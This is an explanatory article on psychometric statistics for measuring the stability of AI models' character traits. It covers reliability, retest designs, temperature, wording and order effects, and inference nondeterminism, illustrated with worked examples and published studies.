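# Statistical measures of how stable an AI model's character is

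## What does it mean to measure the stability of a model's character?

An AI model's character is the set of tendencies that recur in its behaviour and distinguish it from other models. People who use language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, call one cautious and another warm or blunt. Most of the statistics for testing such descriptions come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and personalities.

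The definition adapts one from research on people. Personality there means patterns of thoughts, feelings and behaviour that stay relatively stable and set one person apart from another, as Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016) put it in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*. For a model, researchers can drop the thoughts and feelings and keep the behaviour. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for this approach: one can measure a model's dispositions without first deciding whether it has an inner life. (Both work at a company, Evolutionairy AI.)

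A tendency is part of a model's character if it recurs and distinguishes that model from others. One refusal isn't enough to call a model cautious, because the refusals have to recur. Tendencies that every model shares may matter for safety, but they don't distinguish one model from another. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) estimated how much variation remains after removing what models have in common. They analysed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including morality, and removed both the consensus between models and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The remaining variation, specific to each pairing of model and word, made up between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance, depending on the scale.

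Several groups care whether such differences last. Developers shape a model's dispositions in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and some publish long specifications of the values and personality they intend. Users come to expect a certain manner. Safety assessors want to know whether a model tends to make risky choices, and some social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that all these groups treat models as having stable characters. If a model's caution disappears when someone rephrases the question, a caution score from one questionnaire is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

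### One answer is one draw

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over whole answers, and each answer is a single draw from it.

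Temperature is the setting that controls how the program picks each token. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt should return almost exactly the same text. Measurements then vary little, but Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the most consistent setting may also be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

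Much of the research uses questionnaires written for people. A typical item is the statement "I worry about things", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists call this format a Likert item. Agreement indicates more neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, so the item is forward-keyed. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less neuroticism. To calculate the trait score, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the items.

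Questionnaires mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items because forward-keyed items alone can't distinguish an anxious respondent from someone who tends to agree with any statement. The anxious respondent agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, whereas the other agrees with both.

### True scores, error and reliability

Suppose a model is asked to rate the statement "I worry about things" and answers 2 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.3. Its average answer over endless repetitions would be 3.2, which no single answer can equal. An answer of 4 is 0.8 above that average.

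Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, generalises this:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T, the true score, is the expected value of X over repeated, independent measurements under identical conditions. E, the error, is the difference between X and T in a particular measurement. The theory assumes that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores and with one another. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most evaluations of AI systems already rely on this model implicitly.

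With people, the repeated measurements are imaginary, because someone who takes a test twice remembers the questions or improves with practice. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, recalls that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined solving this by brainwashing the respondent between sessions. *Rejoinder: The Future of Reliability*, a reply to Ellis, concedes that for human beings repeated measurement of this kind is a thought model that can't be tested by experiment. With a language model, researchers can routinely make independent measurements by giving it the same prompts in a new run, with no memory of earlier ones, and they can do this a thousand times.

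Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Suppose the true agreeableness scores of a set of models have a variance of 0.16, and the error in one run has a variance of 0.04. The observed variance is then 0.20, and the reliability is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. If the models were more alike, with a true variance of only 0.04, the same error variance would lower the reliability to 0.04/0.08 = 0.50. Reliability therefore depends on the set of models tested as well as on the questionnaire. Because true scores cannot be observed, researchers have to estimate reliability, usually by giving the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (Groh, 2025) examines this method.

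A reliable score may still not measure the trait it is named after, which is a question of validity. Among the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested on a 300-item personality questionnaire, five returned the same number for every item, whether forward-keyed or reverse-keyed. If one such model always answered 2 and another always answered 4 on a neuroticism scale with only forward-keyed items, their scores would differ by the same amount on every run, and the formula would give a reliability of 1. On a scale with only reverse-keyed items, the order of their scores would reverse. In classical test theory, the true score is whatever repeats across runs, so it includes any consistent response bias, the habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the item says.

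Noise in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, and its correlation with any outside criterion can be no higher than the square root of its reliability. In Lin's example, a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63, even if the criterion contains no error.

### What can vary

"Under identical conditions" can mean several things. A researcher testing whether a score is stable has to decide what to change between measurements, and there are at least five candidates.

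| What changes | Example, starting from "I worry about things" |
|---|---|
| Run | The identical prompt, in a fresh conversation |
| Item | Another statement about the same trait, such as "I keep my cool" |
| Wording | A paraphrase of the statement, or letters in place of numbers for the answers |
| Context | The same item after a conversation about chess, or within a different task |
| Model version | The same prompt after the developer has updated the model |

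A model can be stable under one of these and unstable under another. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT models seemed to have humanlike preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of those preferences. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed the reversals.

The sources of variation also differ in what a change in score means. Variation between runs on an identical prompt is sampling noise by construction. A faithful paraphrase should not change the score, so if it does, that is evidence against the measurement. A change between contexts is harder to judge, since a model that is more careful about drug doses than about chess openings may be behaving as its developer intended. A new version of the model is arguably a new subject. Mixing these sources makes the result uninterpretable.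 For example, if a developer silently updates a model halfway through a before-and-after study, the apparent effect of the treatment may be the effect of the update.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Saying that scores "stayed the same" can mean several things. Mean-level stability means that a group's average score does not change. Rank-order stability means that the members of the group keep their order on a trait. Ipsative stability means that one individual's traits keep their order relative to each other. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) brought the last two ideas to language models and illustrated them with two imaginary people. Rank-order stability holds if Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and ipsative stability holds if Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

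The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how the three can differ. Warmth and bluntness are the same in every context, but caution varies.

| Model | Warmth | Bluntness | Caution, homework help | Caution, legal questions | Caution, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
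| Average | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The models' caution changes between contexts, but the bottom row doesn't show this because the average stays at 4.0. Between homework help and legal questions, the models' order on caution reverses (a rank correlation of −1), although each model still scores highest on caution, then warmth, then bluntness. Between homework help and medical questions, A remains the most cautious and C the least (a rank correlation of +1), but C's caution falls below its warmth. A buyer choosing the most cautious of the three would care about the first kind of change, and someone who knew C as more cautious than warm would notice the second.

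In real data too, the change in a group's average score is a poor guide to how well its members keep their order, and vice versa. Ibáñez and colleagues gave 234 Spanish adolescents a personality questionnaire at age 12 and again at 15. Average neuroticism hardly moved, from 54.3 to 55.1, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.42. About 12% of the participants had dropped by more than measurement error would explain and about 10% had risen by more than that, so these changes nearly cancelled in the average. Average conscientiousness fell sharply, by 0.81 of a standard deviation, but its correlation was 0.45, about the same as for neuroticism.

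### What counts as the individual?

Language models are harder to count than people. One set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that define the model, serves many conversations at once, and a short instruction can make it answer as a pirate or a tax lawyer.

Philosophers face the same difficulty. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity a mind would belong to if language models had minds. The weights are the obvious candidate, but the philosopher David Chalmers objects that they do not change during a conversation and that they produce wildly different behaviour across contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may pass between data centres and one chip handles many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find the single conversation more promising, because the model's internal processing carries information forward from each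 token to later ones. They also defend two views that give a role to the persona, the character a model adopts, citing evidence that some directions in a model's internal activity correspond to coherent, repeatable personas.

A statistician has to choose a unit of analysis, even without settling where the mind is, and published studies choose differently. Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models, in its default state, as one respondent, but noted that what counts as an individual model remains an open question. In part of their study, Kovač and colleagues had a single model play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and checked whether the characters kept their order. Differences between personas would be unwanted variation in the first design, but they are what the second is meant to measure.

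The choice changes the reliability figure. Ellis illustrates the general point with an example from the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. A person has one true score when tested in good light, another in bad light, and a third when the lighting varies at random. All three are legitimate, and what counts as signal in one can be error in another.

Suppose that the variance between language models is 0.16 and the run-to-run variance is 0.04, as in the earlier example, but that the persona also varies, which adds 0.20 within each model. Of the run-to-run variance, 0.03 comes from chance differences in how conversations open, and only 0.01 comes from redrawing an answer at the same point in the same conversation. The total variance is 0.40 in every case.

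| The individual is | Signal | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| The weights with one persona | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| A single conversation | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The same answers can support a verdict of "unstable" or "almost perfectly stable", depending on the unit. Neither verdict is a mistake, but the researcher has to name the unit for either to mean anything. The sensible unit depends on who is asking. A developer whose published specification covers every use of a model needs the unit in the first row, while a company that deploys the model under one fixed set of instructions can reasonably use the one in the second.

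The unit of analysis also determines how much evidence there is. A thousand answers from one model at temperature 1 are a thousand observations, but Lin objects to analysing them as a thousand participants, because they all come from the same weights. This error, called pseudoreplication, makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), treats the model as the unit of analysis when a researcher averages 20 runs for each model. Twenty runs from each of three models therefore give 60 observations, which is enough to estimate each model's average fairly well, but any claim about how models differ in general rests on a sample of only three.

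## Does a model give the same answers when it is asked again?

When psychologists measure test-retest reliability in people, the interval between the two tests is hard to choose. After an hour, people remember their answers and repeat them, which makes the questionnaire seem more reliable than it is. After five years, some people have really changed, which lowers the correlation just as measurement error would. A few weeks is a common compromise, although people's moods on the two days still add noise.

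A language model carries no memory or mood from one run to the next. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* lists the remaining sources of variation: the random choice of tokens, tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, and unannounced updates to the model. Repeating a prompt after five minutes therefore mostly tests sampling noise, while repeating it three months later through a company's interface also tests the effect of any changes the company has made since.

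### Minutes, days and months

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how much chatbots' answers changed between back-to-back runs and over several weeks. The study tested political judgments, not personality, but the same design can be used for personality. Every day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice in a row to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5. The two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. After that, the gap grew slowly, by another 0.06 to 0.14 points between runs 25 days apart, except for the French company Mistral's chatbot.

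Mistral had moved the account to a new system on day 15, and the main visible sign was a renamed menu option. The chatbot's average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its scores moved towards zero, but the difference between its two daily runs also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46. Someone who only repeated the prompt within minutes would have concluded that the chatbot had become more stable and missed the change in its answers.

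Even two tests a month apart can miss a temporary change. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its predecessor, Opus 5, gave neutral scores far more often than usual. At the highest effort setting, 14% of its scores on those days were zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. It then went back to normal, and Vasilyev found no documented change that would explain the episode.

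Researchers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of a model through the developer's programming interface, but this may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that, with a dated version of GPT-4o, the effect it measured averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, which is plausible but unconfirmed. An update doesn't always change a trait score, however. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores held steady across two versions and about four months of fortnightly tests.

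### Three ways to score a retest

Suppose four models answer a ten-item caution questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, and then answer it again. With x for a model's first score, y for its second, x̄ and ȳ for the averages over models, and n for the number of models, three common statistics are:

Pearson correlation = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Exact agreement = number of models with x = y, divided by n

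Mean absolute change = Σ|x − y| / n

The invented scores below show three possible outcomes of the second test.

| | First run | Retest: all fall | Retest: A and D swap | Retest: D collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Model C | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model D | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.74 |
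| Exact agreement | | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Mean absolute change | | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

When every model loses a full point, the correlation is still perfect, because the formula subtracts each run's average and so removes the fall. When A and D swap places, no score moves by more than 0.3, but the correlation turns strongly negative because the models' scores were so close to begin with. When D's score collapses, the other three are identical to the first run, so exact agreement still looks fairly high even though the most cautious model has become by far the least cautious.

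All three statistics look good if the researcher sets the temperature to 0. The model in the earlier example answers 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so two independent runs give the same answer with probability 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.46. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it answers 3 every time and agreement is 100%, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed. Near-perfect agreement at this setting mostly confirms that the program is nearly deterministic. Rounding differences can still change the answer when two tokens are almost tied.

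The sum of squared shares in that calculation is called Simpson's index. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to score the stability of a model's "self-image", asking each question, such as what the model's favourite ice cream flavour is, ten times. Ten identical answers score 1 and ten different ones score 0.1. The index runs slightly high in small samples because it includes comparisons of each answer with itself, which are a tenth of the total here. The model above would average 0.51 instead of 0.46. Of 18 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 out of 100 on all 15 of the benchmark's tasks, so its index on this task was above 0.5. The benchmark classes this task as self-awareness, which seems a stretch because greedy decoding would bring almost any model close to the maximum.

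### People after two weeks, models a hundred times

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 adults aged 18 to 30 the same seven questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The questionnaires were the BFI-2 (a 60-item test of five broad traits), the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (which makes respondents choose between two options), and reworded versions of both. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.716 to 0.931.

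Four models, ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, then completed each questionnaire 100 times. The study scored each BFI-2 trait as a sum from 12 to 60. With the original wording, the variance ranged from 1.38 (a standard deviation of about 1.2 points) for GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 11.87 (about 3.4 points) for Llama's neuroticism. The two small models, ChatGLM and Llama, generally varied more than the two large ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that models are much less stable than people.

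That conclusion doesn't follow, because the correlations show how well 60 people kept their positions relative to one another, whereas the variances show how much one model's scores vary around their average. The paper asserts that an individual person's variance is close to zero, but each person took each questionnaire only twice, and a correlation of 0.764 for agreeableness means that some people's scores changed between the two attempts.

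The published figures allow a fairer comparison. For neuroticism, the variance between the four models' averages is about 83.2 and the average variance within a model is about 6.3, so reliability is 83.2/(83.2 + 6.3) = 0.93. The last column of the table below gives the same calculation for the other traits.

| BFI-2 trait | People, two-week correlation | Models, reliability calculated from the published figures |
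|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this measure, the models do at least as well as the people on four of the five traits, but this doesn't show that the models are more stable.

The two small models score about 34 on neuroticism and the two large ones about 18, and this wide spread inflates reliability. Four models are also too few for a firm estimate, and there was no two-week gap between their runs in which anything could change.

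### When a coefficient misleads

An older study shows how much the result depends on what the statistic compares. In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tested GPT-3 twice in December 2022 and six other models twice in June 2024. The two tests were five days apart, with no updates in between, according to the paper. For each model and each of 21 scales, they calculated weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation. Weighted kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with partial credit for near misses. The intraclass correlation, in the form they used, resembles Pearson's correlation but also falls when all the answers shift by the same amount.

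The paper counted a scale as stable if its intraclass correlation was at least 0.50 and the confidence interval excluded zero. Of the 21 scales, 17 were stable for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. The paper concluded that the models had limited stability over time.

These coefficients compare a model's answers to the separate items of a scale, so they can be low even when the trait score stays the same. GPT-4's conscientiousness score was 3.67 on both dates, but its kappa was −0.20, which means less agreement than expected by chance. Its answers had risen on some items and fallen on others, and the changes cancelled out.

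The opposite happened with GPT-4o on altruism, a scale of only four items. The published mean and standard deviation imply scores of 4.75 on one date and 5.00 on the other, so one answer had changed by one point. Kappa was 0 because every answer on one of the dates was a 5. That left no differences between items to reproduce on the other date, and chance alone would have produced as much agreement. GPT-3 scored 4.75 both times and got a kappa of 1.00, so a one-point change on one item can be the difference between a kappa of 1 and a kappa of 0.

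### The change that appears when nothing has happened

Mean absolute change ignores the direction of each change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Random variation therefore makes it greater than zero even for a model that hasn't changed, and a researcher needs to know how large it is in that case.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, measured how much a model's answers to a personality questionnaire change when it is asked again. They had each model play 100 personas, told each persona about a life event such as a promotion or a divorce, and asked it to reflect on the event. Each persona completed the 44-item questionnaire before the event and after the reflection. As a check, each persona also completed it twice in separate conversations with no event. Across eight models, trait scores on a scale from 1 to 5 moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points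 without an event, and by 0.100 to 0.237 points after an event and reflection.

All eight models changed by more than their own floor, but by very different margins. InternLM3-8B, a small open model, changed by 0.237 points against a floor of 0.028. GPT-5.5 changed by 0.100 against a floor of 0.064, so nearly two thirds of its apparent change was present without any event. Answers varied somewhat between conversations even though the questionnaires used greedy decoding (temperature 0).

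The floor doesn't show what caused the excess. The model wrote its reflections at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness that the no-event retest lacks. Announcing the event without asking for a reflection also pushed every model above its floor, so that randomness can't be the whole explanation. But a retest with no added text can't show whether a story about something trivial would also have moved the scores.

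Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes a null test a standard step, to check that two samples from an unchanged model show no real difference. Kaplan notes that a well-known comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included a similar test. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

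### Refusals and second attempts

Models sometimes decline to answer, or answer in a form that the researcher's program can't read, and how the researcher handles these cases affects the measured agreement between runs. Suppose a model rates an item 3 with probability 0.5, rates it 4 with probability 0.3, and refuses with probability 0.2. If a refusal counts as an answer, two runs agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the researcher drops the refusals, the two ratings have shares of 0.625 and 0.375, and agreement rises to 0.53. Asking again until the model gives a number also produces 0.53, but the dataset then has no gaps to show that the model refused.

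Excluding refusals can instead make a model that nearly always refuses look less stable than it is, because refusing is its most repeatable behavior. Either way, the statistic describes only the occasions on which the model complied. Discarding every questionnaire that contains a refusal excludes even more data. With 60 items and a 1% chance of refusal on each, about 45% of runs would be discarded.

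*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) excluded runs that ended in refusals or errors, while Vasilyev repeated such runs in a new chat. Bodroža and colleagues first told the models to pretend to be human and, if that failed, added "Please, pretend just for the sake of the game". This approach changes the prompt as well as selecting the answers.

Keeping refusals in the trait score causes a different distortion. ChatGLM3-6B often refused items on one reworded version of the BFI-2, and Wang and colleagues report that this lowered its scores. Its average extraversion score was 30.8, against 37.9 on the original wording, and the variance of its conscientiousness score rose from 5.1 to 9.2. A reader who saw only those numbers might mistake the effects of refusals for low extraversion and unstable conscientiousness.

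It is better to count refusals separately. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared people and models on the same survey, reported the share of invalid answers for both (0.2% to 0.8% for people) and found that some models had declined to make a hiring decision. For a trait such as caution, such a refusal is part of the behaviour the score is meant to measure, so a researcher who keeps asking until the model complies removes some of the evidence.

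## How far do answers move with temperature, wording and question order?

Researchers can raise or lower the variation between identical runs by changing the temperature. They can also hold the temperature near zero and change the wording or order of the questions.

### What temperature does to an answer

The probability of each possible next token i comes from a raw score, or logit, z(i), which the model computes:

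p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model can only agree or disagree with a statement, with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probability of agreeing rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.85. At T = 2 the power is ½, and the probability falls to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.55), or about 0.60. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token instead, and the model always agrees.

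Temperature never changes which option is most likely, but it changes the average answer. For example, a model might rate an anxiety item 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 at T = 1. Its average rating is then 1.28 at T = 1, 1.87 at T = 2 and exactly 1 at T = 0. At very high temperatures all five ratings become equally likely and the average approaches 3, whatever the model's tendencies.

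High temperatures also produce answers that aren't ratings. If 100,000 non-rating tokens equally share a total probability of 0.001 at T = 1, their combined probability grows so much at T = 2 that the model gives a valid rating only about 14% of the time. Real models spread this probability less evenly, so the loss is usually smaller, but a score measured at a high temperature may still cover only the answers that a program could read.

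Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six small open models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion rose (r = 0.50). The other three traits showed no significant trend. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou relate the pattern to research on creativity in people. The pull towards the midpoint is a simpler possible explanation, and would account for the result if neuroticism started above 3 and extraversion below it.

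The design can't settle this because each model answered each item only once at each temperature. Answers became less stable above about 0.5, where a single answer is a poor estimate of the average. Pooling the six models may also have hidden opposite trends in individual models.

### What greedy decoding hides and magnifies

Most studies of wording and order use temperature 0, because any change in the answer must then come from the prompt (or from rounding). But the size of that change can be very misleading. In the example below, a model rates an item either 2 (disagree) or 4 (agree), and a researcher tries two paraphrases.

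| Probability of a 4, original wording | Probability of a 4, paraphrase | Rating at temperature 0 | Average rating at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Falls from 4 to 2 | Falls from 3.04 to 2.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | Stays at 4 | Falls from 3.90 to 3.10 |

The first paraphrase hardly changes the model's probabilities but completely flips the greedy answer. The second changes the average ten times as much without changing the greedy answer.

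For items with fixed choices, researchers can avoid both problems by reading the probabilities of the options directly. The expected rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. For the earlier model that averages 3.2, a hundred runs at temperature 1 would estimate that figure with a standard error of 0.06. Calculating it from the probabilities requires no repeated runs and has no sampling noise.

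This works only if the developer exposes the probabilities and the first token is the answer. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer's probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to sample.

### Why temperature 0 is not quite repeatable

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the resulting differences between runs mainly to batching, although people often blame the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch, which users can neither see nor control, affects the order in which the server adds the numbers.

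The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this remedy from the more familiar one of fixing the random seed, which makes the sampling repeatable but not the arithmetic. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), model-serving software has begun to adopt the batch-independent method.

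A questionnaire answer is usually a single digit, so a small difference has little text over which to build up. The answer can still change when the top two scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on small open models and compared the token probabilities. Most barely varied between runs, but those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably.

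This follows from the formula, because with two options, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either option by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A change of 0.05 in the gap moves a probability of 0.50 by about 0.0125, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0005.

### Measures of spread

Suppose a researcher asks one item in n different wordings. Four measures describe how far the answers move:

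Standard deviation = √[Σ(x − x̄)² / n]

Flip rate = number of paraphrases whose answer differs from the original's, divided by the number of paraphrases

Normalised entropy = −Σ p(k) ln p(k) / ln C

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

Here x is the answer to one wording, p(k) is the share of answers that choose option k, and C is the number of options. The total variation distance compares two answer distributions, p and q, such as those for two wordings. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. It is 0.04 for the first paraphrase in the table above and 0.40 for the second.

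Two sets of answers can have the same flip rate and entropy but different standard deviations. Suppose a model rates an item 4 in its original wording and in eight of ten paraphrases. If it answers 3 to the other two, the standard deviation over the paraphrases is 0.4. If it answers 1 to them, the standard deviation is 1.2. The flip rate is 20% and the normalised entropy is 0.31 in both cases, because neither measure depends on how far apart the answers are. That distance matters for a trait score, so the standard deviation is usually more informative there. The flip rate is easier to interpret for a choice such as refusing or complying.

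Another weakness of entropy is that it can be high even when wording has no effect on a model's answers. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) average a model's answer probabilities over many rephrasings and use the entropy of that average to measure sensitivity to the prompt. A model that answers yes half the time to every wording gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a model that always answers yes to half the wordings and no to the rest. Errica and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which largely rules out the first case. With sampled answers, a researcher can correct for it by subtracting the average entropy of the separate wordings from the score.

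Some studies instead divide the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses it to compare models across temperatures, and warns that a mean near zero inflates it. The coefficient is also a poor fit for a scale from 1 to 5, because it depends on the direction in which a trait is scored. If a model averages 1.5 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of 0.4, its coefficient is 27%. Scoring the same answers as emotional stability turns the 1.5 into 4.5 and lowers the coefficient to 9%.

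### Early tests with small changes

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments at temperature 0, requiring one-word answers such as yes or no. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the number of spaces after a colon, and measured the share of answers that stayed the same (one minus the flip rate).

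Falcon-7B gave a valid answer to every question in one format, but to none when the format had one extra space. GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% of its answers, depending on the change. Shu and colleagues also reversed the order of the options, replaced yes and no with true and false, and negated the statements in two ways. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all four tests, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at the results.

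Most of these models were small, and all are now old. Also, when a model fails to answer at all because of a space, that reflects its grasp of instructions more than its character.

### PERSIST: 250 orders and 100 paraphrases

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They also adapted both for language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". They put the questions in 250 random orders, prepared 100 paraphrases of each question, and collected more than two million answers. They report 25 models in the abstract and 29 in the methods, without explaining the difference.

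Tosato and colleagues set the temperature to 0 except when they compared reasoning modes, so the spread they found is not sampling noise. Rounding may have flipped a few nearly tied answers, but the changes to the prompt must be the main cause.

Their main result is that even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale in their answers to individual questions. A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten question orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

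Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour. In this example the 5 is three standard deviations from the mean, but the shift is only from "agree" to "strongly agree". However, an average over many questions can hide a few whose answers vary much more. The evidence about very large models is also thin. Tosato and colleagues used DeepSeek's two 671-billion-parameter models only in the reasoning comparison, so Llama 3.1 405B is the only very large model they tested at temperature 0.

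Larger models gave more consistent answers overall. They also described themselves in more extreme terms, as more agreeable and less neurotic than people usually do. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain in consistency may therefore be a ceiling effect, because a model that always answers 5 has no room to vary upwards.

Question order mattered when the model could see the earlier questions and its own answers, but not when each question was asked in a fresh conversation. This makes it closer to a context effect than to noise. Paraphrasing produced more spread than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly in the 19 smaller models.

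Keeping the conversation history made the smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. The reported p-value for those four is below 0.001, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with four observations. The observations must have been questions rather than models, so the result is weak evidence about large models beyond those four.

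Reasoning increased the spread in most of the models tested. This comparison used temperature 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0, so sampling noise can enter at every token of the reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to question order.

The models often became more certain of each final answer even as their answers varied more. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead it to answer 2 and half to answer 4, and it gives each final answer a probability of 0.99. The model looks almost certain on every run, but its ratings across runs have a standard deviation of 1.

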